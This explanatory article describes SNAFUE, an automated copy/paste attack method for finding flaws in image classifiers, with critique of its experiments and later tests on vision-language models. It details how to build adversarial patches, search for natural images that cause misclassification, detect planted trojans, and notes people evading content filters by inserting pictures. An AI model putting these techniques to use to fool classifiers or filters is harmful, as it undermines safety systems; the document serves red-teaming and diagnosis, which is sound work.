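# SNAFUE: automated copy/paste attacks for finding flaws in image classifiers

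## Copy/paste attacks and the case for automating them

SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings) is a method for finding mistakes in image classifiers, neural networks that sort photographs into a fixed list of categories. Stephen Casper, Kaivalya Hariharan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced it in 2022. The user names two categories, and SNAFUE searches a large set of ordinary photographs for ones that make the classifier output the second category when they are shrunk and pasted into pictures from the first.

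*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes a program that found that pasting a small picture of a cat into a photograph of a photocopier can lead the classifier to label the photograph "printer". The program found this without being told to try cats. This is a copy/paste attack, in which one natural image pasted into another causes an unexpected misclassification. An "attack" in this field is any input built to cause an error, whatever the motive, and here the motive is to find faults so they can be repaired. The source class is the true class of the picture under attack (photocopier), and the target class is the wrong class the attack aims for (printer).

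Researchers had been making copy/paste attacks by hand since 2019, a few at a time.

### The classifier and its embeddings

The network that Casper and colleagues attacked is a ResNet18, a fairly small design, trained on the ImageNet collection to assign a photograph to one of 1,000 object classes. Pixel values go in at one end, and each layer of the network turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones. By the last layer but one, the whole photograph has become a list of 512 numbers, its embedding. The final layer computes a score for every class from that list:

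score(class) = w · h + b

Here h is the embedding, w is a list of 512 weights the network learned for that class, and b is a constant. A last step turns the 1,000 scores into percentages that add up to 100, which are called the network's confidence in each class.

Pasting in the cat changes the embedding h, and the network outputs "printer" instead of "photocopier" whenever the printer score is the higher of the two. The cat can cause this error without resembling a printer, because it only has to shift h along directions that carry more weight for "printer" than for "photocopier". Embeddings can also be used to measure how similar two pictures are to the network, since the final layer treats pictures with similar embeddings similarly, even if a person would see nothing in common between them. SNAFUE compares pictures by their embeddings, which makes it fast and gives it its name.

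### Why use natural photographs

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network err. In the classic kind, an algorithm changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice, choosing changes that raise the network's confidence in a wrong class. An adversarial patch confines the change to one small region, where it can be conspicuous. Such attacks are reliable but teach very little about the network. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, observe that pixel-level changes look to a person like noise or mild texture, so they reveal little beyond the fact that the attack works.

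An engineer worried about photocopiers might start with a test set of labelled photographs, but such a set covers few of the possible combinations of objects. ImageNet's validation set holds 50 photographs of each of 1,000 classes. There are 999,000 ways to put an object from one class into a picture of another, so even if all 50,000 photographs showed different pairings, they would cover only about a twentieth of them. A network can therefore score well on the set and still respond badly to many unfamiliar combinations. Engineers can also test a network on images altered in known ways, such as blurring, restyling or rotating, but this finds only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for.

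Engineers would like an attack that finds failures outside the test set and that a person can describe in words. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues partly achieved this by building patches with an image generator, a network that produces pictures, instead of adjusting individual pixels. They wanted patches that would make a classifier label images of bees as "fly". The pixel-level patch was a jumble of fine patterns with no coherent objects, while the generator's patch contained coloured circles, which anybody can describe.

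An optimiser made that patch and was free to put in anything that worked. The colourful balls may be what fools the network, or it may be some faint texture that no person would pick out. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues ask whether their own patches fool the network through their interpretable qualities or through "hidden motifs". Looking harder at the patch can't answer that question, so it can't establish that the network takes a bee with colourful balls for a fly.

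A real object can also fool the network, more or less. If coloured circles matter, then an ordinary, unoptimised photograph of something with coloured circles should work too. Pasting a traffic light into one image changed the network's classification from a bee, with 55% confidence, to a fly, with 97% confidence.

This is a good test, because a wrong description of the patch would most likely have led to a photograph that had no effect. It isn't conclusive, because a traffic light has a dark casing and straight edges as well as circles, and one photograph can't show which of these features the network responds to. Several photographs that share the circles and little else would narrow it down, which is one reason to look for sets of natural patches rather than single ones.

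Natural patches also matter in practice because anyone can paste one photograph into another without special equipment. People who post pornography online have already evaded content filters by inserting unrelated pictures into their images. However, the combined image is artificial even when both photographs are real. A network's response to a bee with a traffic light pasted over it is evidence of how the network combines features, but only indirect evidence of how it will respond to photographs that people actually take.

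### The attacks people made by hand

Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues (2019) gave the first and best measured of the early demonstrations in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They wanted to map everything the ImageNet classifier InceptionV1 had learned to detect. They ran a million photographs through the network, recorded the activity pattern at one random position in each, and arranged these patterns on a plane so that similar ones sat close together. Then they divided the plane into cells, averaged the activity in each cell, and generated an image to represent each average. The result is an atlas of small synthetic images, each marked with the class it most supports.

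To compare two classes, they sorted these pictures by how much more each one favoured one class than the other. Among those that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale", they noticed something that looked like the red stitching of a baseball. They attributed this to a single detector responding to both the stitching on balls and the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark. When they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer became "great white shark". A larger baseball changed the answer to "baseball". Using the same method, they found that something resembling a steam locomotive pushed "snorkel" towards "scuba diver", apparently because the network used its locomotive detector for air tanks. Noodles pushed "frying pan" towards "wok", though less strongly.

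Carter and colleagues then measured how often their attacks worked, which later work with hand-made attacks mostly did not do. For each of the three pairs, they tested ten patches on 1,000 ImageNet training images of the source class. The patches changed the classifier's answer to the target class in about two out of five images, and in about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also compared each attack with a patch of random noise, to check that the patches, such as the baseball on the whale, were not working merely by covering up the object.

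Two in five is a high rate for patches that people thought up by looking at an atlas, but it covers only three pairs of classes, which the authors picked because the atlas showed something promising there. They note that not every comparison yields such a patch, that they tested only one network, and that "a different approach would most likely be more effective" for finding patches systematically.

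Two other groups got their ideas from single neurons, the individual numbers inside a network. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes such as corridors and swimming holes, rather than ImageNet's objects. Their program searches for a logical formula that matches the parts of images where a neuron is most active, for example "water OR river, AND NOT blue". A formula's score is the area where the neuron is active and the formula holds, divided by the area where at least one of the two is true, so a perfect match scores 1. Formulas of up to ten terms scored 0.099 on average, against 0.059 for single words, so they do describe the neurons, but only loosely.

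Mu and Andreas inspected neurons that feed directly into the final layer, so the weights show which classes each neuron supports. One neuron that supported "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into an image of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". This worked for most sizes and positions of the igloo, as long as it was not too small. Pasting a cradle into a street scene to produce "fire escape" worked less reliably.

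They also tried their edited images on other networks trained on the same scenes. The igloo did not fool all of them, which suggests that the flaw is specific to the original network. Recolouring the water of a swimming hole blue made many of them classify the image as "grotto", and the authors suspect a bias in the training photographs. Distinguishing these two kinds of flaw is useful, but a person had to find the neuron, choose the picture and make the edit each time.

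*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann, Bau and colleagues, 2022) replaced the formulas with English phrases. Its system, MILAN, takes the 15 images that most activate a neuron and searches for a description d that makes log p(d | images) − log p(d) large. This favours descriptions that people would give for these images but seldom for others. MILAN described one neuron in an ImageNet classifier as responding to both animals and vehicles. Hernandez and colleagues chose three photographs containing neither and pasted in objects of the kinds the neuron detects. The classifier gave wrong answers that they considered unrelated to the pasted objects. In their main example, pasting in a military vehicle produced the label "amphibian", which they count as an animal class.

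That example is weaker than it sounds, because ImageNet's "amphibian" class refers to amphibious vehicles. A network that outputs it for a picture containing an armoured half-track has made an understandable error. The demonstration also covers just one neuron and three photographs, and was only meant as a small check on a hypothesis about neurons with mixed descriptions.

Neuron explanations can also miss flaws. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) criticises Mu and Andreas's formulas for describing only a neuron's highest activations, which are the top 0.5% in the scene network. Such descriptions won't help find a pasted object that works by moderately raising the activations of several neurons. The search also starts with an odd neuron and ends with the classes it affects, so a user who wants to know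 what makes the network classify a photocopier as a printer has no obvious neuron to start with.

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues' generator patches start from a chosen pair of classes. This matters because features that make the network mistake a bee for a fly need not be features of flies in general. A traffic light caused that mistake, but when the researchers generated pictures only to maximise the network's output for "fly", little in them resembled a traffic light. In another attack, a blue object pasted beside an Indian elephant moved the network towards "African elephant". Pictures generated to maximise the output for "African elephant" showed no hint of blue.

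Once the computer had made the synthetic patches, however, people did the rest. They looked for recurring shapes in the patches, thought of real objects with similar shapes, found photographs and tested them. They tried at most ten natural patches per attack, except in one attack meant to make the network classify traffic lights as flies. The published figures show only the 6 source images, out of 50, on which the pasted photograph most increased confidence in the target class, so a patch that fooled the network on just those 6 would look as successful as one that fooled it on all 50. The traffic light example therefore shows that the flaw exists, but not how often a traffic light would make the network classify a bee as a fly, or how many other pairs of classes have a similar flaw. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept and suggest automation because it would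 scale and would keep people's expectations from shaping the interpretation. For example, someone guessing which object would make the network classify a photocopier as a printer would probably try paper trays and scanners well before trying cats.

In the 2023 revision of the SNAFUE paper, Casper and colleagues count nine earlier copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The ones from Hernandez and colleagues worked only on single images. The count excludes Mu and Andreas's examples because they attacked a scene classifier. Nine is very few compared with the 999,000 ordered pairs of ImageNet classes.

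### From diagnostics to oversight

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell posted a preprint on SNAFUE in November 2022 and presented it as a poster at the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety at NeurIPS 2022. In the abstract, they describe the method as a diagnostic tool, which engineers need because good results on a test set do not guarantee safety in use. They used SNAFUE to look for weaknesses in an ordinary classifier and also for trojans, which are flaws they had planted themselves.

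The 2023 revision keeps the algorithm but changes the stated purpose to scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose behaviour is too extensive to check by hand. Casper and colleagues treat human attention as the scarce resource. The earlier work needed a person at every step, whereas they want a human only "after the loop", to look at a finished set of patches and see what they have in common. The new purpose sets a higher standard for the method, because a diagnostic tool is useful if it finds some real faults, but a tool for oversight must also present them so that a person can understand them quickly and correctly.

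The paper describes the work as both red teaming, which means searching a system for failures before others encounter them, and interpretability, which means explaining in human terms what a network has learned. Each successful patch is a failure, so the work qualifies as red teaming. Whether it qualifies as interpretability depends on the patches having something in common. If pasting many different cats into images of photocopiers makes the network label them as printers, that pattern is a general fact about the network, and anyone can test it with images of cats and photocopiers that the program never used.

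The cat result describes the classifier's behaviour, but it doesn't show which of the 512 numbers the cat alters or how training led the classifier to associate cats with printers. Carter and colleagues suspected that adding noodles made the classifier more likely to answer "wok" because the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans. Cats may likewise appear beside home printers more often than beside office photocopiers, but someone would have to count the training photographs to find out.

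## How SNAFUE finds natural patches

To find photographs that make the classifier label photocopiers as printers, SNAFUE first uses an optimiser to design a few synthetic patches. It then searches 265,457 candidate photographs for ones with similar embeddings and tests only the 300 best matches. Testing every candidate on 50 pictures of photocopiers would mean running the classifier about 13 million times, and repeating the process for each new pair of classes.

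This relies on the assumption that if a synthetic patch makes the classifier output "printer", a photograph with a similar embedding will tend to do the same. That is plausible because the final layer's only input is the embedding. But SNAFUE embeds each patch on its own, whereas in an attack the patch takes up a small part of a larger picture, and the network may respond differently to it there. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues saw signs of this in 2021 with a patch designed to produce the answer "pufferfish". On its own, the patch looked like a crane to both them and the network. They suspected that shrinking it hid the crane's finer details and left a pattern more like a pufferfish's. Similar embeddings are therefore only a guide to which photographs are worth trying.

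### Making the synthetic patches

The synthetic patches come from BigGAN, an image generator that turns a class label and some random numbers into a picture. SNAFUE keeps BigGAN's weights fixed and adjusts the numbers passing through one of its layers. It pastes the picture into photographs of the source class, measures the classifier's confidence in the target class, and calculates which small adjustments would raise that confidence. Training a patch takes 64 rounds, with 32 insertions in each.

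In symbols, the program looks for the adjustment δ that minimises

average of [−log p(target | photograph with patch)] + λ₁ · TV(patch) + λ₂ · log q(target | patch alone)

The average runs over different source photographs, patch positions and distortions such as random resizing, so the patch can't depend on the quirks of one picture. In the first term, p is the attacked classifier's confidence in the target class. The term falls from about 4.6 when that confidence is 1% to about 0.1 when it is 90%. TV stands for total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises fine, noisy patterns. In the last term, q is a second classifier's confidence that the patch by itself belongs to the target class. Without this term, the optimiser could produce a picture of a printer. The two λs weight the penalties.

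The 2021 method could add two more penalties to make patches look realistic. One used a discriminator, a network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, and the other favoured patches that a classifier could confidently assign to some class. SNAFUE drops both. This makes sense because people no longer have to study the synthetic patches. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues had also found that attacks were generally less successful and slower to make when they had to meet more requirements at once.

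The generator is useful even when nobody looks at its pictures. In the 2021 comparison of seven ways to make patches, adjusting the pixels directly, with no generator or realism penalties, was the least effective at fooling the network. SNAFUE also adjusts BigGAN's inputs, which Casper and colleagues found improved the patches. They list this as a change from the 2021 method, but according to the final version of the 2021 paper, that method did this too.

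For each pair of classes, SNAFUE trains 30 synthetic patches and keeps the ten that fool the classifier best.

### The candidate photographs

Casper and colleagues took their candidate images from existing collections. They list 50,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, 100,000 from TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), 57,500 from OpenSurfaces (a catalogue of surface materials) and 37,953 from the rest of Broden, a collection of labelled objects, parts and textures. Four more images are for their tests with planted flaws. The search doesn't use the labels, so any other set of images would work.

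These numbers add up to 245,457, which is 20,000 short of the stated total. The researchers probably used all of TinyImageNet but listed only its training images, leaving out the 20,000 images in its validation and test sets. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Tiny-ImageNet-200*, describe 100,000 training images, 10,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet* gives the same split, with 500, 50 and 50 images for each of 200 classes.

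If that is right, nearly two thirds of the candidates come from ImageNet, and 120,000 of them show only 200 kinds of object. SNAFUE therefore has far more chances to find a harmful photograph of those objects than of things ImageNet seldom shows.

The program runs every candidate and the ten synthetic patches through the classifier under attack and records their embeddings. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) describe SNAFUE again in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* and report that embeddings from the second-to-last layer worked best of those they tried. The candidates' embeddings don't depend on which classes the user chooses, so the program computes them once and reuses them in every attack.

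### Weighting the embeddings

Ten patches that cause the same error can differ in ways that have nothing to do with it, such as the colour of the background. SNAFUE therefore reduces the influence of features (positions in the embedding) that vary a lot among the ten. For each of the 512 positions it computes the coefficient of variation, cv, which is the standard deviation across the ten patches divided by their mean. (A tiny constant added to the mean prevents division by zero.) Then it sets

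feature weight = 1 − cv, or 0 if cv is greater than 1

and multiplies the numbers in the synthetic embeddings by these weights. To compare a candidate's embedding u with a weighted synthetic embedding v, it uses cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when their numbers are in the same proportions. These embeddings contain no negative numbers, so the lowest possible similarity is 0, which occurs when no feature is active in both.

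Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512, and two synthetic patches had the embeddings (2, 0, 1) and (4, 6, 1). The first position has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so its cv is 0.47 and its weight is about 0.53. The second position also has a mean of 3, but its standard deviation is 4.24, so its cv is 1.41 and its weight is 0. The third position has the same value in both patches, so its weight is 1. Before weighting, a candidate photograph with the embedding (0, 5, 0) has a similarity of 0.82 to the second patch, because both are large in the second position. Weighting changes that patch's embedding to (2.11, 0, 1), which reduces the similarity to 0.

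SNAFUE weights only the synthetic embeddings, so a position with weight 0 still adds to the length of the candidate's embedding and lowers the candidate's similarity. For example, the candidates (3, 0, 1) and (3, 5, 1) differ only in a position that is supposed not to matter, but the first has a similarity of 0.99 to the weighted second patch and the second has only 0.53.

The rule also heavily penalizes features that appear in only some of the patches. If a feature is present in five of the ten and absent from the rest, its cv is at least 1.05, so its weight is 0. Suppose cats and some unrelated object could each make the classifier label a photocopier as a printer, and half of the synthetic patches exploited one weakness and half the other. The features specific to either one would then get a weight of 0, and the search might miss both. The weighting works better for a pair of classes with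 one dominant weakness than for a pair with several.

A second weighting is meant to give more influence to the more successful synthetic patches. If g is the average rise in target-class confidence that a patch causes, with any fall counted as zero, then

patch weight = (g − lowest g) / (highest g − lowest g)

The best patch gets a weight of 1 and the worst gets 0, and SNAFUE multiplies each patch's whole embedding by its weight. But cosine similarity depends only on proportions. Multiplying (4, 6, 1) by 0.2 gives (0.8, 1.2, 0.2), which is exactly as similar to every candidate as before. As Casper and colleagues write the formula, the weighting can only remove the worst patch, whose embedding becomes all zeros, and any that tie with it. A patch that barely beats the worst counts as much as the best. Multiplying the similarities, rather than the embeddings, by the weights would give the intended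 effect. The mistake probably does little harm, since the program has already discarded the 20 weakest of the 30 patches.

### From 300 photographs to ten

SNAFUE scores each candidate by its highest similarity to any of the synthetic patches, so a candidate needs to resemble only one of them. It excludes a candidate if the classifier ranks the target class among its ten most likely answers for the photograph alone. Without this step, a search for things that make photocopiers look like printers would mostly return photographs of printers. SNAFUE then keeps the 300 highest-scoring candidates of the rest.

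At this step, the program pastes real photographs into other photographs for the first time. It stores every patch at 64×64 pixels, enlarges it to 100×100 and inserts it at random positions into 256×256 pictures, where it covers about 15% of the area. That is more than twice the default of one sixteenth that Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used for their patches in 2021. SNAFUE tries all 300 patches on the 50 validation photographs of the source class and keeps the ten that most raise the classifier's confidence in the target class. Casper and colleagues also calculate success rates on 50 photographs per class, presumably the same ones, so the ten patches would probably do a little worse on new photographs of the same class.

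This last test takes 15,000 runs of the classifier. Training the 30 synthetic patches takes 61,440 insertions, and each takes more computation than an ordinary run because the program must also trace the effect of each adjustment back through the classifier and the generator. Even if every insertion took as much computation as five runs, the whole attack would need the equivalent of about 320,000 runs, a fortieth of the 13 million needed for brute force. Comparing the embeddings for one attack takes only about as much arithmetic as putting a single photograph through the network. The reduction matters most in a broad search, such as the 5,000 pairs of classes that Casper and colleagues later tested.

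The researchers chose the numbers 30, 10 and 300 arbitrarily, then tested their effect by attacking 100 random pairs of classes with different settings. Using anywhere from 4 to 64 synthetic patches gave about equally good natural patches. Screening more natural candidates gave better ones, as expected, since the best ten of a large pool should be at least as good as the best ten of a smaller pool inside it.

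The result for synthetic patches, that extra ones don't help, is more informative. Training them is the slowest part of the method, so a user could save much of the computing time by making fewer. But Casper and colleagues suspect that the optimiser keeps finding the same weakness, in which case SNAFUE may miss others. They suggest training patches to differ from one another. The feature weighting would then need to change too, because it discards whatever most of the patches don't share. The test is also limited because the plotted averages seem to cover only the ten most successful of the 100 attacks.

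### Describing the patches automatically

A person is needed only to interpret the ten photographs. Casper, Li and colleagues tried to automate this step too, on five sets of patches. BLIP, an image-captioning model, generated a caption for each photograph, and ChatGPT (version 3.5) then used the ten captions to summarise what all or most of the images had in common.

This worked for a set of cats and a set of young children. It mostly failed for black and white birds, which the classifier associated with killer whales, and for red and orange cars, which it associated with fiddler crabs. The summaries of those two sets named the objects but missed some of the qualities that seemed to matter. ChatGPT reported no common theme in a set of pictures with parallel stripes or bars, which the classifier associated with spatulas. The researchers concluded that a person was clearly better at the task.

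The captions were probably the weak point. BLIP captioned each of the ten pictures separately, so it was likely to name an object without mentioning its stripes. ChatGPT was given the captions but not the pictures, so it couldn't recover what the captions left out.

Later vision-language models can take in several images at once, which removes this bottleneck. *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (2025) shows Claude 3.5 Haiku the images that most strongly activate a neuron and asks for one visual pattern they all share. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) calls this the existing approach and also tries covering up the parts of each image that don't activate the feature. The answer can also be something other than an object. *Relational Visual Similarity* (2025) asks a model for a caption with blanks, so that one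 sentence can describe several pictures of animals made from different fruits.

A fluent description can still be wrong, so *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) tests its descriptions. A model gets up to five examples and writes one sentence about what activates a feature. It then uses that sentence to try to tell new examples from random ones. The test is scored with F1, which combines the share of chosen examples that are right with the share of right examples that were chosen. A perfect score is 1. In early results, adding heatmaps that highlight parts of each image typically raised F1 by about 0.2. Heatmaps could also help with SNAFUE's patches when ten photographs have several things in common and it isn't clear which of those things fools the classifier.

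Later work has also kept the method of captioning first and summarising afterwards. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) has a language model explain features from captions of image fragments, each paired with a number for how strongly the fragment activates the feature. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) describes VisDiff, a more careful version that looks for differences between two sets of images. GPT-4 proposes differences from captions, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, ranks the proposals against the images themselves. Every SNAFUE attack produces a natural comparison set, the 290 photographs that had similar embeddings but fooled the classifier less.

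These systems describe neurons and datasets, so their results don't give a success rate for SNAFUE's patches. Abstract patterns also seem to be harder than objects. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) says vision-language models have made great progress on everyday pictures, but it treats Bongard problems as difficult. In these problems, the solver must state the rule that separates two sets of abstract drawings. Stripes shared by ordinary photographs should be much easier, and a current model that sees all ten pictures together would very likely name the stripes.

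A program could then test whether the stripes matter. It would paste in new photographs of striped things, along with plain versions of the same things, and count how often each kind makes the classifier output "spatula".

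## What the search found in an ordinary ImageNet classifier

In three experiments, Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on a ResNet18 with no planted flaws. They tested the nine pairs of classes that people had already attacked by hand, 5,000 pairs that the classifier tends to confuse, and 100 pairs whose classes have little in common. SNAFUE found thousands of harmful photographs for the similar pairs and almost none for the dissimilar ones. The experiments lack some important controls, so it is hard to tell how much of this success comes from what the photographs show.

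### Repeating the nine known attacks

Carter and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues, and Casper, Nadeau and colleagues each contributed three of the nine attacks. Hernandez and colleagues' attacks worked on single photographs, so SNAFUE attacked those same photographs. For the other six, SNAFUE's patches had to work across the whole source class. SNAFUE found successful patches for all nine pairs. In most cases the patches had features similar to those people had found by hand, and some had features nobody had reported.

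The similar features matter more than the success itself. SNAFUE can fool the classifier at least once for almost any pair of similar classes, so it was likely to succeed on nine pairs known to be vulnerable. But it found these features without anyone specifying them in advance. Carter and colleagues had worked on a different network, InceptionV1, so a feature that fools both networks probably reflects something the networks share, most obviously their training photographs. This evidence is weaker because Casper and colleagues judged the similarity themselves, already knowing the earlier results.

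### Five thousand easily confused pairs

To choose similar classes, the researchers ran the classifier on the validation photographs and averaged its confidence in each wrong class. They then attacked each of the 1,000 classes five times, using the five wrong classes with the highest average confidence as targets. Each attack had ten natural patches, for a total of 50,000.

Most of the patches did poorly. Only 3,451, or 6.9%, had a success rate of at least 50%. Among the 5,000 patches that were the best for their pair, 963, or 19.3%, reached that level (the paper prints 19.5%). If any patch for a pair reaches 50%, the best one must too, so all 3,451 should come from those 963 pairs, an average of 3.6 each. About four out of five pairs had no strong patch, but the vulnerable pairs tended to have several, which helps with interpretation.

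Casper and colleagues say they found hundreds of sets of weaknesses that are easy to describe. The claim is plausible, but they didn't ask anyone to rate the sets, and they call the examples they show "cherrypicked".

They also report that in all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one patch fooled the classifier on at least one photograph. This test is very easy to pass, because ten patches and 50 photographs give 500 attempts per pair. If pasting in something arbitrary produced the target class 1% of the time, and the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The classifier also confuses these classes without any patch. A standard ResNet18 misclassifies about 30% of ImageNet's validation photographs, so for many pairs, some source photographs would need only a small change to be misclassified as the target.

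### What the control leaves open

For comparison, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the centres of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same ratio as SNAFUE's candidates. They report a 10.4% success rate for these patches, which is apparently the share that reached 50%.

When the goal is to make the classifier label photocopiers as "printer", this control pastes part of a printer into the images. A classifier that then outputs "printer" has hardly made a mistake, so the control sets a high standard. SNAFUE's patches did about two thirds as well, which is impressive because the classifier doesn't rank the target among its ten most likely answers when shown those photographs alone. But this comparison doesn't measure how well unrelated photographs would do by chance.

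Some of SNAFUE's success may come from choosing the best ten of 300 candidates. Casper and colleagues don't describe a control that tests 300 random photographs and keeps the best ten. Such a control would also show whether the synthetic patches are needed at all. The researchers saw little difference when they used fewer synthetic patches, but they don't report trying none.

Another problem is that a patch hides about 15% of the picture. If a photocopier and a printer differ mainly in one part, covering that part could cause the error whatever the patch shows. Carter and colleagues used patches of random noise to check for this. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) test for it more directly in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*. They mask the region where the patch will go and discard any picture that the model then gets wrong. They also measure success on different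 pictures from those they used to choose the patches.

The search seems to have selected and scored the patches on the same 50 photographs, which probably inflates the results only modestly. A patch with a true success rate of 40% has about a 10% chance of working on at least half of 50 photographs, while one with a true rate of 20% has almost no chance. The count of 3,451 therefore probably includes some patches that work slightly less than half the time, but few that rarely work.

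The successful patches often share a theme, such as cats, which is the strongest evidence that they work through their content and not just by covering the object. But SNAFUE chose the 300 candidates for their similarity to the synthetic patches, so they may already have a lot in common. If 200 of them showed cats, we'd expect six or seven cats in the best ten even if cats had no special effect. Ruling this out would require showing that cats are more common among the best ten than among the other 290.

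### Clothing and traffic

For the third experiment, Casper and colleagues chose ten classes of clothing, such as "apron" and "sweatshirt", and ten related to traffic, such as "fire engine" and "street sign". They attacked every clothing class with every traffic class as the target. They used clothing because it often appears with people, and they wanted to learn how a vehicle's vision system might fail to detect a pedestrian.

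The synthetic patches usually fooled the classifier, but the natural ones usually didn't. Only one of the 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the source photographs, though 54% worked on at least one, and 87 of the 100 pairs had at least one such patch.

This is the same low threshold as before, though here the classes are much less likely to be confused without a patch. The 54% means at least 540 of the 50,000 combinations of patch and photograph succeeded, an average of at least 5.4 per pair. If those successes were spread randomly across the pairs, almost every pair would have had at least one. Thirteen had none, so some pairs are clearly more vulnerable than others.

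Casper and colleagues conclude that the limitation lies either in SNAFUE or in copy/paste attacks generally. They could find out which by testing every candidate photograph on one clothing–traffic pair. This should take only hours on a modern graphics card, though it would be far too slow for thousands of pairs. If the test found strong patches, SNAFUE's search would have missed them; otherwise, the problem would lie in the candidate photographs or in copy/paste attacks themselves.

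The experiment provides little evidence about pedestrian safety in either case, because the classifier labels whole pictures and has no class for pedestrians. A targeted attack also succeeds only if it produces one particular wrong answer, whereas a car that fails to detect a person is dangerous whatever it detects instead.

### Biased photographs and learned equivalences

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of flaw among the successful attacks. One is dataset bias, where the classifier has learned a pattern that holds in its training photographs but not in general. Pasting cats into pictures of envelopes makes it output "carton", presumably because people like to photograph cats in cardboard boxes. Pasting young children into pictures of tandem bicycles makes it output "tricycle". Qraitem and colleagues cite earlier work that found another bias in the "carton" class. Its photographs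 often contain Chinese characters, and models misclassify other pictures containing them as cartons.

The other kind is a learned equivalence, where the network treats different things as alike even if they don't appear together in its training photographs. For example, black and white birds push the classifier towards "killer whale". Few photographs of killer whales probably include magpies, so the network is probably relying on a black and white pattern that the two animals share. Similarly, red and orange cars push it towards "fiddler crab", and parallel stripes push it towards "spatula".

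This distinction affects how to repair the network. An engineer could reduce the carton bias by adding photographs of cartons without cats and cats without cartons. More photographs of killer whales might not help with the birds, because black and white colouring would still be a good clue. The network would need examples in which that clue is misleading, such as SNAFUE's patched pictures with their correct labels.

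But the researchers infer these causes from the patches and don't check them against the training photographs. The stripes are a doubtful case. Many spatulas have parallel slots, so the classifier may simply be recognising part of a spatula.

Errors on ordinary photographs give some evidence for both kinds of flaw. *NatADiff* (2025) examines unedited pictures that a larger network, ResNet-50, misclassifies, and maps which regions push it towards the wrong class. The network labels a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplow, which looks like dataset bias. It labels a snail as a cockroach, apparently because it associates dark ovals with cockroaches, and both the snail and its shadow contribute to the error. The examples are few and the explanations are partly guesswork, but they show that similar errors can happen without any pasting.

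### Five ways the search can fail

Casper and colleagues list five ways SNAFUE can fail to produce a useful result. For example, the candidate photographs may not include the harmful feature, or SNAFUE may miss a feature they do include, as it did with most of the planted triggers.

Sometimes the patches simply resemble the target class. In one attack with "Indian elephant" as the target, SNAFUE returned pictures of African elephants. The classifier must have ranked "Indian elephant" eleventh or lower for these pictures, or the filter would have removed them. This result isn't much help to an engineer, since the two species obviously look alike.

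This failure could matter a lot for the experiment with 5,000 pairs. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so about 600 attacks start with a dog, and most of those probably target another breed. A patch showing a third breed may pass the filter and count as a success without revealing anything surprising.

Other sets of patches have no visible theme, so they show that the classifier makes an error but not why. Some have more than one theme. If several of the ten photographs show brown animals and several show green grass, a person can't tell which of these causes the error. The researchers don't report how often each of the five failures occurs, so we can't tell how many of the 963 vulnerable pairs were informative.

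### Pasted objects, logos and words in newer models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that irrelevant content also misleads vision-language models, even though they learn from far more varied pictures than a ResNet18 does and can answer questions about them. The size of the effect varies enormously.

Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, come closest to a copy/paste attack with ordinary objects. They took 4,050 ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes and used an image editor to add up to four objects to each. They avoided simple pasting because models could comment that the picture looked edited. Objects associated with a different class lowered the accuracy of four open models the most, while objects associated with the correct class lowered it little or not at all. Accuracy fell further when the added objects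 were larger or more numerous. The added objects didn't cover the main one, so hiding it can't explain the errors.

In one example, a model correctly labelled a ray as a fish, but answered "vehicle" when a tyre lay beside it. The mistake is less clear than it looks, because the question asked about the "main object" and the model's written reasoning treated the tyre as more prominent. But misunderstanding which thing the question is about can't fully explain such errors, because *Back to the Question* (2026) reports that extra images make three open models less accurate even when the models correctly identify the relevant image.

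Flaws caused by dataset bias also persist. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 124 misleading associations from real pictures. In one, a model describes a person walking with ski poles as skiing. None of the 15 models tested got more than 37.9% of the original questions right, while random guessing would have scored 40.7%. The questions came from GPT-4o's mistakes, so GPT-4o was guaranteed a low score. But OpenAI's o3, which played no part in the selection, scored 29% on these questions and 85% on ordinary ones, so different models evidently share many of these associations.

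SNAFUE's basic design also works on newer models. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) generates pictures that make a vision-language model report an object that isn't there, then looks for real photographs that resemble them. It found more than 19,000 clusters of misleading photographs for three open models. DASH doesn't paste images together, so its results are more natural than SNAFUE's. In a later test with such photographs, GPT-4o-mini correctly said the object was absent 77% of the time, while several open models did so less than half the time.

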